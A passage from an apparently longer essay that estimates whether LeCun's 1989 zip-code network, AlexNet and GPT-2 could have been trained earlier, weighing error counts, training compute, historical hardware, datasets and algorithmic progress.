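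| Version | Passes | Examples shown | Training errors (of 7,291) | Test errors (of 2,007) | Test error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 167,693 | 45 | 82 | 4.09% |
| + cross-entropy loss | 23 | 167,693 | 0 | 87 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW | 23 | 167,693 | 0 | 72 | 3.59% |
| + shifted pictures | 60 | 437,460 | 123 | 43 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLU | 80 | 583,280 | 106 | 32 | 1.59% |

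(The error rates in the cross-entropy and shifted-picture rows correspond to 88 and 44 errors, so the script probably rounded its counts down.)

The improved network cut errors from 82 to 32, or about 60%, with the same training digits, the same number of parameters and the same amount of computing per digit. That would have been a large improvement for the Postal Service. If errors fell independently on the five digits of a zip code, the copy of the 1989 network would misread about 19% of zip codes and the improved one about 8%. Real errors are not independent, because one person writes all five digits. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, finds that programs that do well on isolated digits may still do poorly on whole numbers. Le Cun and colleagues also reported that their follow-up network got its error rate down to 1% by declining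 to read about 9% of the digits.

Karpathy then trained the old network on 50,000 digits, about seven times as many as before, for 100 passes, and it made 54 errors. Adding the modern methods cut this to 24. The extra data alone removed 28 errors and the methods alone removed 50, but together they removed only 58. Shifting the pictures and dropout partly compensate for having few examples, which would explain why the two gains overlap so much. A researcher in 1989 would have done better with the later methods than with seven times the data.

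He concluded that a larger dataset would have been an effective way to improve the 1989 system without increasing the time it took to read a digit. But a hundred training passes through 50,000 digits is 5 million examples, 30 times the original number, and would have taken the SUN-4/260 about three months. Somebody would also have had to label the digits.

### How far the error counts can be trusted

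Karpathy reports errors on a training set and a test set but mentions no validation set for choosing the settings. He appears to have checked the test error after each change before deciding what to try next. This usually makes the final test error lower than the error on new data would be, because some changes are kept after lowering the test error by luck.

Chance can't explain most of the drop from 82 errors to 32. If each test digit is treated as a separate trial, an error count typically varies by about its own square root, so 82 errors could easily have been 73 or 91. The drop is nearly five times its standard error of about 10.7, and the true ratio is probably higher because both networks were tested on the same digits. The smaller changes are less certain. The rise from 82 to 87 with cross-entropy could easily be chance, and the improvements of 15 errors from AdamW and 11 from dropout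 are each little more than one standard error.

The change of data matters more than the reuse of the test set. Karpathy believed that the 1989 postal digits no longer existed, so he used MNIST, a collection of digits handwritten by census workers and high school students. He shrank its images from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16 and randomly drew as many as the 1989 dataset contained. Bottou and Yadav reconstructed 50,000 MNIST test digits that the collection's creators had never distributed, and used them to check 25 years of results on the same 10,000 test digits. The error rates were slightly off, but the ranking of the programs mostly held up. *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits* concludes that a shift in the kind of data is far more dangerous than using a good test set too often.

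The postal digits have very probably survived. Stanford distributes 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits, with thanks to LeCun and the neural network group at AT&T's research laboratories. According to a fuller description of the same data at Florida State University, the digits came from the US Postal Service and were straightened to remove their slant and scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. The counts and image size match those in the 1989 paper.

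The postal test set is also harder than MNIST. It is "notoriously 'difficult'", according to Stanford's note, and a 2.5% error rate on it is excellent. Two people who tried it averaged 2.5%. Karpathy's 1.59% is lower than that, almost certainly because his pictures were easier. If his improved network had reached 2.5% on the postal set, it would have halved the 5% error rate of 1989, which is still a big gain but smaller than 60%. A few digits that nobody can read limit how much larger the gain could be. Running his code on the surviving digits would show the actual gain.

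Karpathy's baseline made 45 errors on its training digits, while the original made only 10. A weak baseline would exaggerate the value of everything he added. But a closer fit to the training digits wouldn't have helped the baseline much, since the test errors didn't improve when cross-entropy brought the training errors down to zero. The training rule is a more serious concern. LeCun's group adjusted the step size for each parameter and Karpathy's copy did not, so some of AdamW's gain may come from restoring what he had left out.

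### The extra training time

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite the experiment as evidence that better algorithms contributed to progress in image recognition. They write that Karpathy cut the test error by more than half "without using additional compute or data". The data was the same, but they are wrong about the compute, because training went from 23 passes over the data to 80. The compute needed to read a digit after training stayed the same.

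The modern version makes 3.5 times as many passes over the training data, which would have turned three days on the SUN-4/260 into about ten and a half. Karpathy says that training time went up almost fourfold, to almost 12 days. Even that may be a little low for a 1989 machine, because AdamW does around 15 arithmetic operations per parameter at every step. If the network takes a step after each digit, as the original did, this adds roughly a third to the work of plain gradient descent.

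The mistake changes the size of the effect. At the original 23 passes, the best result Karpathy reports with later methods is 72 errors, down from 82, a 12% improvement that could be due to chance. He gives no figures for shifted pictures or dropout at 23 passes. So the experiment is good evidence that later methods would have helped a researcher willing to wait 12 days, but weak evidence that they would have helped one who had only three.

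Training the original network for longer hardly improved it, because it had already learned nearly everything it could from its 7,291 pictures. The shifted pictures gave it something new to learn in the additional passes, which made the extra compute useful. It is therefore hard to credit the whole gain to either the method or the hardware.

The laboratory could certainly have run a twelve-day job on a workstation it already owned, and could have afforded to. It is harder to say whether anyone could have found the combination of methods, and the answer depends first on which of them existed at the time.

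### Which of the methods existed in 1989

Shifting the images gave the biggest single gain, removing 29 of the 50 errors. LeCun was already using data augmentation in 1989, though Karpathy didn't see it in the digit paper and wondered whether it was a more recent innovation. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, another study LeCun published that year placed each hand-drawn digit in four positions to make a set of 480 images. He did this to build a small dataset for comparing network designs, and it would have been easy to try it on the postal digits. Data augmentation became a normal part of this work in the 1990s. According to a copy of LeCun's MNIST page at Rose-Hulman, some experiments enlarged the training set with randomly shifted, scaled, skewed and compressed copies.

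Cross-entropy loss was also available. Sara Solla, Esther Levin and Michael Fleisher found in *Accelerated Learning in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) that networks learned markedly faster with it than with squared error. John Bridle proposed softmax for neural networks at about the time LeCun's paper came out.

Kunihiko Fukushima used ReLU units in a layered image-processing network in 1969, but they only became popular for training deep networks around 2010. Karpathy found that ReLU alone did little for LeCun's network, so a researcher who tried it in 1989 would probably have gone back to tanh.

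Most of the parts of AdamW were known by 1989. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, and Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter changed how it handles weight decay to make AdamW in 2017. But Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used momentum, a running average of recent slopes, in their 1986 work on backpropagation. Robert Jacobs proposed an adaptive step size for each parameter in 1988, and LeCun's version of Newton's method did something similar. Stephen Hanson and Lorien Pratt discussed weight decay at a conference in 1988. Kingma and Ba added a simple combination that works on many problems with little adjustment. Karpathy used a step size of 3 × 10^-4, which he treats as a reliable default, but somebody in 1989 would have had to find a good value by trial.

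Dropout is the only one of the modern methods that clearly did not exist in 1989. Geoffrey Hinton and his students introduced it in 2012. Stephen Hanson's *A Stochastic Version of the Delta Rule* (1990) describes the most similar early method, which adds random noise to a network's weights during training, but it appeared a year after the zip code reader and few people adopted the method.

On this evidence, methods that existed in some form in 1989 account for 39 of the 50 errors Karpathy removed, taking the count from 82 to 43. Dropout and ReLU account for the other 11. This split depends on the order in which he added the methods, because dropout and shifted pictures both reduce overfitting, and whichever he added first gets more of the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu handle the same problem in their data by averaging over every possible order, but Karpathy tried only one. Even so, it is hard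 to argue that dropout accounts for most of the gain.

This weakens the explanation that missing ideas held back the digit reader. LeCun's group lacked a few ideas, but mainly it had not combined the ones that already existed. Those methods were scattered across papers, and in 1989 nothing indicated that they were the ones to combine.

### Where the gains ran out

After the 32-error result, Karpathy tried a few more modern techniques, including weight normalization, which separates the size of each unit's weights from their direction. They brought no substantial improvement. He thinks others, such as residual connections and normalization between layers, only become relevant in much larger networks, where they keep training stable.

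Karpathy also built a "micro-ViT", a tiny vision transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but it couldn't match the convolutional design. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A convolutional network is built to detect a stroke the same way wherever it appears in the picture. A transformer has to learn most of that from examples, and 7,291 small pictures may not be enough.

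Erdil and Besiroglu read this failure as a sign that the transformer is scale-dependent. They compare it to a program that needs 1,000 × N steps to process N items, when another program needs N². The second is faster for any job with fewer than 1,000 items, so someone whose computer can handle only a few hundred would be right to prefer it. Their reading is plausible, but the evidence for it here is slight. Karpathy's attempt was informal, he gives no error count for it, and more tuning might have found settings that worked better.

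Karpathy expects that any further gains would have required a larger network, which would also take longer to read each digit. Someone transported to 1989, he writes, would eventually have been unable to improve the system "without a bigger computer". He reports no run with a larger network, so this is a judgment rather than a result. Later work on MNIST supports it. According to Wagstaff, the best accuracy on the full-sized pictures has reached 99.87%, equivalent to about three errors in 2,007 digits. Karpathy's small network made 24 errors on that many digits when trained on 50,000 examples. The record-setting programs are far larger than the 1989 network. Training a network only ten times its size for the same 80 passes through the original 7,291 digits would have taken more than three months on the SUN-4/260.

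## Could AlexNet have been trained before 2012?

Like the 1989 digit reader, AlexNet was a convolutional network trained with backpropagation, but it had about 6,000 times as many parameters and trained on 165 times as many images. Training it before 2012 would have required a fast enough computer, enough memory and a million labeled photographs.

### What the Toronto team built

AlexNet passes a 224-by-224-pixel color image through five convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every output of the previous layer. The result is a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The convolutional layers do about 92% of the arithmetic, but the fully connected layers hold about 96% of the 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics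 cards.

AlexNet won with an error rate of 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. It would still have comfortably beaten the runner-up, which combined several classifiers based on hand-designed image features and had an error rate of 26.2%. The computation needed to train one network is therefore the right figure to compare with what earlier machines could do.

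Most of AlexNet's design dated from the 1980s and 1990s. Of its less usual features, Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked ReLU as the most important. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny color images, a four-layer network with ReLU reached 25% training error six times faster than one with tanh. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without ReLU. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps but kept the fully connected layers from overfitting. The other additions mattered less. One of them, which scales down a unit's output when its neighbors have large outputs, cut the error by 1.2 percentage points.

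### How much computing it took

Epoch AI puts AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The layer sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues published lead to the same number. They give the network about 724 million connections, and at six FLOP per connection the sum is:

724 × 10^6 connections × 6 FLOP × 1.2 × 10^6 pictures × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP

The two cards had a combined rated speed of about 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so at full speed they would have done 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP in five and a half days. The actual run therefore reached about 31% utilization. A less skilled team or an older chip could easily have had lower utilization, so the estimates for earlier machines use both 30% and 10%.

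### The same run on older machines

Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, released in late 2006, was the first card that could run CUDA. Its rated speed was about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a ninth of the combined speed of the two cards used to train AlexNet. One 8800 GTX would have needed 52 days to train AlexNet at 30% utilization and 155 days at 10%. The longer estimate may be more accurate because the card had no shared cache, a small fast memory on the chip that reduces waiting for data. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported that a program ran two to three times faster just from being moved from a GTX 285 to the next generation's GTX 480, and credited the newer card's shared cache.

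Memory is a harder limit. AlexNet, as Krizhevsky trained it, would not have fit on a single 8800 GTX, a 2006 card with 768 megabytes of memory. The network's parameters take up 240 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Training also stores a gradient and a running average of gradients for each parameter, which brings the total to 720 megabytes. The remaining 48 megabytes could not hold the intermediate results for a batch of 128 images, which need at least 330.

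Eight of those 2006 cards would have cost a few thousand dollars and had as much memory as the two cards used in 2012, with almost as much rated speed. But Krizhevsky's cards could read and write each other's memory directly, while the 2006 cards had to exchange data through the host computer, and eight cards would have had far more data to exchange than two. A reasonable guess is that training would have taken several weeks.

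A smaller network would also have needed less memory. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version on a single card with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, and its error was only 1.2 points higher. It would still have beaten the runner-up by a wide margin, so the memory limit would have made an early AlexNet somewhat less accurate but would not have ruled it out.

For ordinary processors, there are measured speeds to work from. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), trained a digit classifier with 1,000 hidden units on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. With Intel's optimized mathematics library it got through about 196 digits a second. Each digit costs about 4.8 million FLOP, so the processor sustained roughly 9 × 10^8 FLOP/s. At that speed AlexNet would have taken 16 years. A cluster of 400 such processors would have needed 15 days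 if they never had to wait for one another. (A convolutional network reuses its weights, so it makes better use of a processor's cache, and the true times might be shorter.)

Communication would have slowed the training, though. Processors that each work on their own share of the pictures have to combine their corrections to the parameters after every batch. AlexNet's training had about 840,000 batches, and each correction is 240 megabytes, which takes two seconds to send over the gigabit Ethernet common in clusters of the time. Sending it once per batch would have taken 19 days, longer than the calculation itself. Engineers could have avoided most of this traffic, but they would have had to work out a method. Because the convolutional layers hold only 4% of the parameters, every machine could have kept a copy of those layers while a few dozen machines shared the fully connected ones.

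Epoch AI lists two language models from June 2007 that each took more computation to train than AlexNet: 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP on 400 processors and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500. This shows that an organization was willing to use that much computing on a machine-learning model five years before AlexNet. But these models predicted words from counts of word sequences, which machines can tally separately and add up at the end, so they don't prove that a neural network would have trained well on the same hardware.

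ASCI Red, a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, passed 10^12 FLOP/s at the end of 1996. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 18 days at 30% utilization and 54 days at 10%. The machine had hundreds of gigabytes of memory, spread over thousands of processors, and a much faster network than an office cluster. The run was technically possible in 1997, but anyone who might have wanted to do it lacked the money and permission. The laboratory had bought ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons and would have refused a request for two months of its time to classify photographs.

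### Repeating the sum with later methods

The 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured shows that AlexNet's own recipe wasted a lot of computing. The size of that saving depends on details of their method. They used publicly available code to train AlexNet and more than a dozen later networks, with nearly the same standard settings for each.

The standard recipe cuts the step size tenfold after every 30 passes through the training data, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown lowered the step size smoothly instead. This often increased the measured reduction in training computation by a factor of two to four, while the networks' final accuracy stayed about the same.

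Newer networks did not always need less compute. VGG-11, from 2014, used more than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, though its final accuracy was higher. GoogLeNet, from the same year, used 4.3 times less than AlexNet. ShuffleNet used 25 times less by 2018, and EfficientNet-b0 used 44 times less in 2019. Hernandez and Brown credit sparser connections, residual connections, better choices of network size, automated searches for good designs, and batch normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training to keep them in a manageable range.

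The last column of this table shows the earlier times divided by 44. The ranges run from 30% to 10% utilization, and the Pentium 4 rows use the measured speed.

| Machine | AlexNet's 2012 recipe | With 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards (2012) | 6 to 17 days | 3 to 9 hours |
| One GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 52 to 155 days | 1 to 4 days |
| 400 Pentium 4s (2005), ignoring communication | 15 days | 8 hours |
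| One Pentium 4 (2005) | 16 years | 4 months |
| Teraflop supercomputer (late 1990s) | 18 to 54 days | 10 to 30 hours |

With the methods of 2019, someone with one desktop computer and enough time could have matched AlexNet's accuracy in 2005, and a supercomputer could have done it in about a day in 1997. Memory would not have been an obstacle either, because SqueezeNet, a 2016 network, matched AlexNet with a fiftieth of its parameters, or about 5 megabytes. It also needed 3.6 times less compute in Hernandez and Brown's test.

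These times are somewhat optimistic. The target accuracy of 79.1% is slightly below the 81.8% that a single AlexNet achieved in the contest. Networks with sparse connections also tend to leave more of a chip idle for lack of data, so a 44-fold reduction in operations may shorten training by a smaller factor. The figure also excludes the computation used in the automated search that produced EfficientNet.

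Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think the 44-fold figure underestimates algorithmic progress, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet, which was itself a large advance over earlier systems. Enlarging those systems to match its accuracy would have taken far more compute, and they suggest that new capabilities of this kind might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. They add that the later networks could have done better with settings tuned for this target, that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original, and that they ignored savings from lower-precision numbers and faster graphics-card code.

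Only some of this would have helped on an older machine. Better tuning would have cut the training time in 2005 too, but lower precision would not, because chips then gained little or nothing from it. If AlexNet was an advance in its own right, the last column stays the same, but the methods before 2012 were even worse, which strengthens the case that researchers lacked something other than fast hardware.

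Erdil and Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to 124 published image classifiers and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months. Over seven years, that would be about a 650-fold reduction. But their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from four to 25 months, which corresponds to a reduction of between two-million-fold and 10-fold.

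The rate also depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. In their calculations, the halving time was about eight months for networks that get 60% of pictures right with a single guess and less than one month for 88%. An old design may never reach 88%, however long it trains, so almost any method that does appears to save an enormous amount of computation. For an AlexNet-level result on old hardware, the 44-fold figure is safer because it comes from networks that people actually trained to that accuracy.

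### Networks on graphics cards before AlexNet

By 2012, people had been training neural networks on graphics cards for years. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Switzerland did much of this work, lists an example from 2004. Programming the cards was awkward. According to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), a programmer before 2007 had to translate the whole problem into graphics operations. In 2005, for example, Steinkraus and colleagues wrote their network's calculations as instructions for coloring the pixels of triangles.

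The results were modest. Their best usable card trained a network 3.3 times as fast as a plain program on the Pentium 4, but Intel's library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card's real advantage was about 1.5-fold. A rival card from ATI ran seven times as fast as the plain program, but it rounded numbers to 24 bits and its error rate after training was twice as high. In 2006 Chellapilla and colleagues reported in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* that running convolutional networks on a card gave a speedup of 3.1 to 4.1 times, while better code on an ordinary processor gave 2.4 to 3.0 times.

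Even at the speed of the 2005 card, AlexNet would have taken more than ten years to train. Training sped up quickly after CUDA arrived. By 2010, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke reported in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* that they could train about 100 times as fast as on a CPU, and they expected this to make it possible to train on large sets of high-resolution photographs. Their CPU code may not have been fully optimized, but that would not explain the whole gap.

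Cireşan and colleagues came closest to AlexNet. In 2011 they trained convolutional networks with up to eight hidden layers on GTX 480 and 580 cards, which cut training from months to days. They used tanh and ordinary backpropagation, without ReLU or dropout. On CIFAR-10 they reached 19.5% error, the best published result at the time. Without shifting the training images, the error stayed above 28%. Their deeper networks also learned in fewer passes through the training data than shallow ones, at a time when many researchers thought backpropagation could not train deep networks well.

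Schmidhuber (2021, *2011*) recounts that a network from this line of work, which he calls DanNet, won four image contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. In one, for reading traffic signs, a group of networks made fewer mistakes than people, who got 1.19% of the signs wrong, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014).

Epoch AI estimates that the traffic-sign system built by Cireşan's group took 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP, less than 1/400 of AlexNet's compute. The Pentium 4 of 2005 could have done that in 12 days. With the group's methods and enough photographs of road signs, someone with an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten human readers six years before the group did.

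An earlier success on a smaller dataset might not have changed much. Hsu writes that DanNet won on smaller datasets and did not change the field of computer vision. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. People who judged methods by that standard would probably not have been persuaded by good results on road signs.

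### Where the pictures would have come from

AlexNet's creators later called ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient", and the case for this is strong. Even with 1.2 million photographs, the network overfit badly until they trained it on random crops and mirror images. Without these altered copies, they would have had to use a much smaller network. Most earlier collections of labeled pictures had only tens of thousands of images.

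Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li built a collection of millions of pictures. She had already built Caltech 101, which had 9,000 pictures, by checking image search results herself over a few months. In 2007 she set out to do the same for about 22,000 kinds of object, with Princeton undergraduates checking the pictures. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in two by using Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they could pay three people to look at each of the 14 million pictures. Li wrote that the project nearly exhausted her laboratory's money.

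AlexNet's training set was about a twelfth of ImageNet, so labeling it at the undergraduates' pace would have taken about a year and a half. A well-funded laboratory could have paid for that without Mechanical Turk. Finding the photographs would have been harder the earlier someone tried, because Li relied on pictures other people had put on the web and on a search engine that could find pictures of a given subject, such as a leopard.

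Better algorithms would not have made up for a shortage of photographs. The most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's test made only four passes over the data, but each pass still used all 1.28 million pictures. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that algorithmic progress increased the effective amount of compute by about 100% a year and the effective amount of data by 38%, though the data estimate is so uncertain that the true value could be zero. The 44-fold saving in compute therefore moves the date when hardware was sufficient back by a decade or more, but leaves the date when enough data was available roughly unchanged.

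ImageNet was available in 2009. A pair of GTX 285s, which ran Cireşan's program two to three times slower than the next generation of cards, could have trained a slightly smaller AlexNet on it in two or three weeks. Neither hardware speed nor a lack of data prevented this from 2009 to 2012. According to Understanding AI, 11 teams entered the first ImageNet contest in 2010, and conventional methods won both that year and the next. Nobody submitted a deep neural network until Hinton's team did in 2012.

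Someone could have built a dataset like ImageNet a few years before Li did, between about 2005, when Mechanical Turk started, and 2009, and trained a network on it with several early CUDA cards or a company's cluster. They would have had to spend the money before there was any sign that a neural network could use so many images. Li's mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far".

In the late 1990s the supercomputer was fast enough, but there was little suitable data to train on. At AlexNet's resolution, 1.2 million photographs fill about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, or dozens of hard drives at the time, and someone would have had to scan most of them from paper or film. The likely substitutes were existing collections, such as the captioned archives of photo agencies or the scanned digits that banks and post offices had already paid people to label. A network with 60 million parameters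 would have been far larger than necessary for tens of thousands of digits. LeCun's 1998 document reader had 60,000 parameters, and the technology was already good enough for banks to use on checks.

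## Could a GPT-2-class model have been trained in the 2000s?

A language model needs no labeled examples, because it learns to predict the next word and the text supplies that word. A shortage of labeled photographs would have held up an early AlexNet but not GPT-2, which needed only computing power and a great deal of text. Dynomight estimates that BlueGene/L could have done the computation in 41 days.

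### How much computing GPT-2 took

OpenAI did not publish GPT-2's training compute, so Dynomight collected four guesses. People on the internet say that OpenAI used 256 of Google's TPU v3 neural network chips for about two days. That would be about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, but nobody has offered evidence. A formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which uses only the number of parameters and the amount of text, gives 1.9 × 10^20 for a single pass through the text, and GPT-2's training made several. DeepMind's Gopher paper reports 2.5 × 10^21 for a model of the same size trained on 14 times as much text. Sevilla and colleagues, who compile such figures, also give 2.5 × 10^21, though Dynomight couldn't work out how they arrived at it. Dynomight rounded these guesses to 10^21.

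The Chinchilla and Gopher figures are less independent than they look. Dividing the Gopher figure by 14 gives 1.8 × 10^20, almost exactly the Chinchilla figure for one pass. The two guesses therefore assume about the same compute per pass and differ only in the number of passes, which OpenAI didn't publish either.

Even the cost of a pass is uncertain. Both guesses imply about 21 billion tokens, or text fragments. At the usual four characters or so per token, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes would be only about 10 billion. A transformer uses nearly every parameter once per token, so at six FLOP per connection a pass would cost:

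6 FLOP × 1.5 × 10^9 parameters × 10^10 tokens = 9 × 10^19 FLOP

On that count, 10^21 FLOP means eleven passes through the text and 2.5 × 10^21 means 28.

GPT-2's training compute can also be estimated from the hardware OpenAI rented. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a record of attempts to match GPT-2 cheaply, OpenAI trained the model on 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. But Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four chips, rated at 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s in total, so the 32 chips may have been 32 boards. At 30% utilization, 32 boards would have performed 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and 32 single chips 6 × 10^20. Dynomight's estimate of 10^21 is a sensible middle figure, but the true figure could easily be two and a half times higher.

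### Testing the 41 days

Dividing 10^21 FLOP by BlueGene/L's November 2005 speed of 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s gives 41 days. The result depends on the date because the laboratory kept enlarging the machine. Dynomight notes that it ran at 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s when IBM first built it, which would have meant 165 days. After November 2005, its speed doubled again.

BlueGene/L's measured speed of 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s comes from Linpack, a benchmark that suits supercomputers unusually well. Ordinary programs ran slower. In 2005 physicists at the laboratory sustained about 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP/s while simulating how molten metal solidifies. In 2006 a quantum-mechanical calculation that spent much of its time multiplying matrices reached 2.1 × 10^14. A transformer also spends most of its time multiplying matrices, so 30% of the Linpack speed is a reasonable assumption for training one, and a very good team might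 have done better.

| Guess at GPT-2's compute | At 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s | At 30% of that | At 10% of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, Chinchilla formula (1.9 × 10^20) | 8 days | 26 days | 79 days |
| 256 chips for two days (8 × 10^20) | 33 days | 110 days | 331 days |
| Dynomight's round figure (10^21) | 41 days | 138 days | 413 days |
| Gopher paper; Sevilla and colleagues (2.5 × 10^21) | 103 days | 344 days | 2.8 years |

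The choice of numerical precision would have had little effect on BlueGene/L's arithmetic speed, because its processors were designed for 64-bit arithmetic and ran 32-bit arithmetic no faster. AlexNet's graphics cards, by contrast, lost seven eighths of their speed with 64-bit numbers. A programmer would still have used 32-bit numbers on BlueGene/L to halve the memory and data traffic.

Training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L would have required a complicated program because no single node had enough memory. The machine had 65,536 nodes, each with two processors and 512 megabytes of memory. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, with a gradient and Adam's two running averages for each, fill 24 gigabytes. The attention weights for one passage of 1,024 tokens add 5 gigabytes. That total is more than fifty times the memory of one node, but the whole machine had 32 terabytes. One workable arrangement is to divide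 the machine into 512 groups of 128 nodes, where each group holds a complete copy of the network and processes one passage at a time. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on batches of 512 passages, so each group would have had one passage per batch.

In this arrangement, the groups would have to combine their corrections to the parameters only once per batch. A batch takes about 17 seconds of arithmetic at Linpack speed, and the exchange takes less than a second because each node sends only its own 1/128 of the corrections. Traffic inside a group is heavier. In a simple design, the 128 nodes exchange partial results several times in each of the 48 layers, which comes to about 2.5 gigabytes per node per batch. Every node had six links to its neighbors, each carrying 175 megabytes a second in each direction. The traffic takes 2.4 seconds if it is spread evenly over all six links, but 14 seconds if it all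 goes through one. Communication would therefore add about a sixth to the training time if the program spread the traffic evenly, and nearly double it if the program used only one link.

So GPT-2 could have been trained in 2005, though it would more likely have taken four or five months than six weeks. If a $290 million machine lasts five years, using it for 138 days costs about $22 million before electricity and staff, or about 500 times what OpenAI paid. Livermore spent more than that on its simulations every year, but no linguistics or computer science department could have afforded it.

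### The same test with a 2026 recipe

*nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) is a small open-source program for training language models on a single machine with eight H100 chips. Karpathy keeps a leaderboard for the time it takes to beat GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. On January 29, 2026, a model trained with nanochat scored 0.2585 after 3.04 hours of training, which cost about $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly $43,000.

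The record time has fallen since. Karpathy switched to 8-bit arithmetic and doubled the batch size, cutting the time to 2.76 hours by February 5. New training text cut it to 2.02 hours in early March. It reached 1.80 hours on March 9, after an AI agent working on its own found improvements on a 12-layer model that also worked on the full-sized one. The latest figure in *Nanochat*, programmerraja's guide to the code, is 1.65 hours on March 14. At the project's machine rate of $24 an hour, a run of 1.80 hours costs $43, a thousandth of the 2019 price.

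These times and prices have to be converted to operations before they can be applied to an older machine. nanochat logged 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP for the January run. That is consistent with the hardware's limit, since eight H100s at their rated 16-bit speed could have done at most 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 10,949 seconds, which implies about 50% utilization. The logged count is an upper bound on what GPT-2-level scores require, because the March 9 run used the same depth, trained on about a quarter less text, and probably took about 3 × 10^19 FLOP.

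The January recipe therefore needed about 1/23 as many operations as Dynomight's figure for GPT-2. The ranges in this table run from 30% to 10% utilization. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese climate computer, ran Linpack at 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s and was the fastest computer in the world from 2002 until BlueGene/L overtook it.

| Machine | GPT-2's 2019 recipe (10^21 FLOP) | nanochat, January 2026 (4.3 × 10^19 FLOP) |
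|---|---|---|
| Teraflop supercomputer (late 1990s) | 106 to 317 years | 4.6 to 14 years |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 3 to 9 years | 46 to 139 days |
| BlueGene/L (November 2005) | 138 to 413 days | 6 to 18 days |

A late-1990s supercomputer would have been too slow to train a GPT-2-class model even with the 2026 recipe. Training would have taken 501 days at peak speed, which no real program sustains. The new recipe needs 23 times less compute, but it moves the earliest feasible date back only from 2005 to about 2002 because the fastest machines were improving so quickly.

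The recipe doesn't depend on the short number formats of modern chips. On graphics cards without the right kind of 16-bit support, *nanochat* falls back to 32-bit numbers, and Karpathy writes in his notes that 8-bit training makes each step slightly worse. Short numbers save time on an H100, but they don't reduce the number of operations, so lacking them is no disadvantage for an old machine.

"GPT-2-class" here means only that a model roughly matches GPT-2's score on CORE, a set of mostly quiz-like tests. Seven identical runs of the first March recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268. Their average was less than 0.001 above GPT-2's score, and three runs fell below it. The March 9 recipe had a much safer margin, averaging 0.269 over five runs. Nanochat is trained on text chosen for its educational value, so a model can match GPT-2 on school science questions and still be worse at continuing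 a news story. Karpathy describes talking to a model of this size as "a bit like talking to a kindergartener".

### Where the savings came from

Karpathy's own summary, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is a 600-fold fall in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Only part of that would help somebody with a 2005 supercomputer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the fall into four factors:

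600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (better data)

The hardware factor comes from Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year, which compounds to a factor of about 6 over seven years. "Learning algorithms" covers changes to the network and its training rule. Byrnes uses "optimizations" to mean work that fits a program to a particular machine. One example is FlashAttention, which computes attention with less traffic to and from memory and alone made some training setups three times as fast. He thinks such work always reaches a ceiling, since a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

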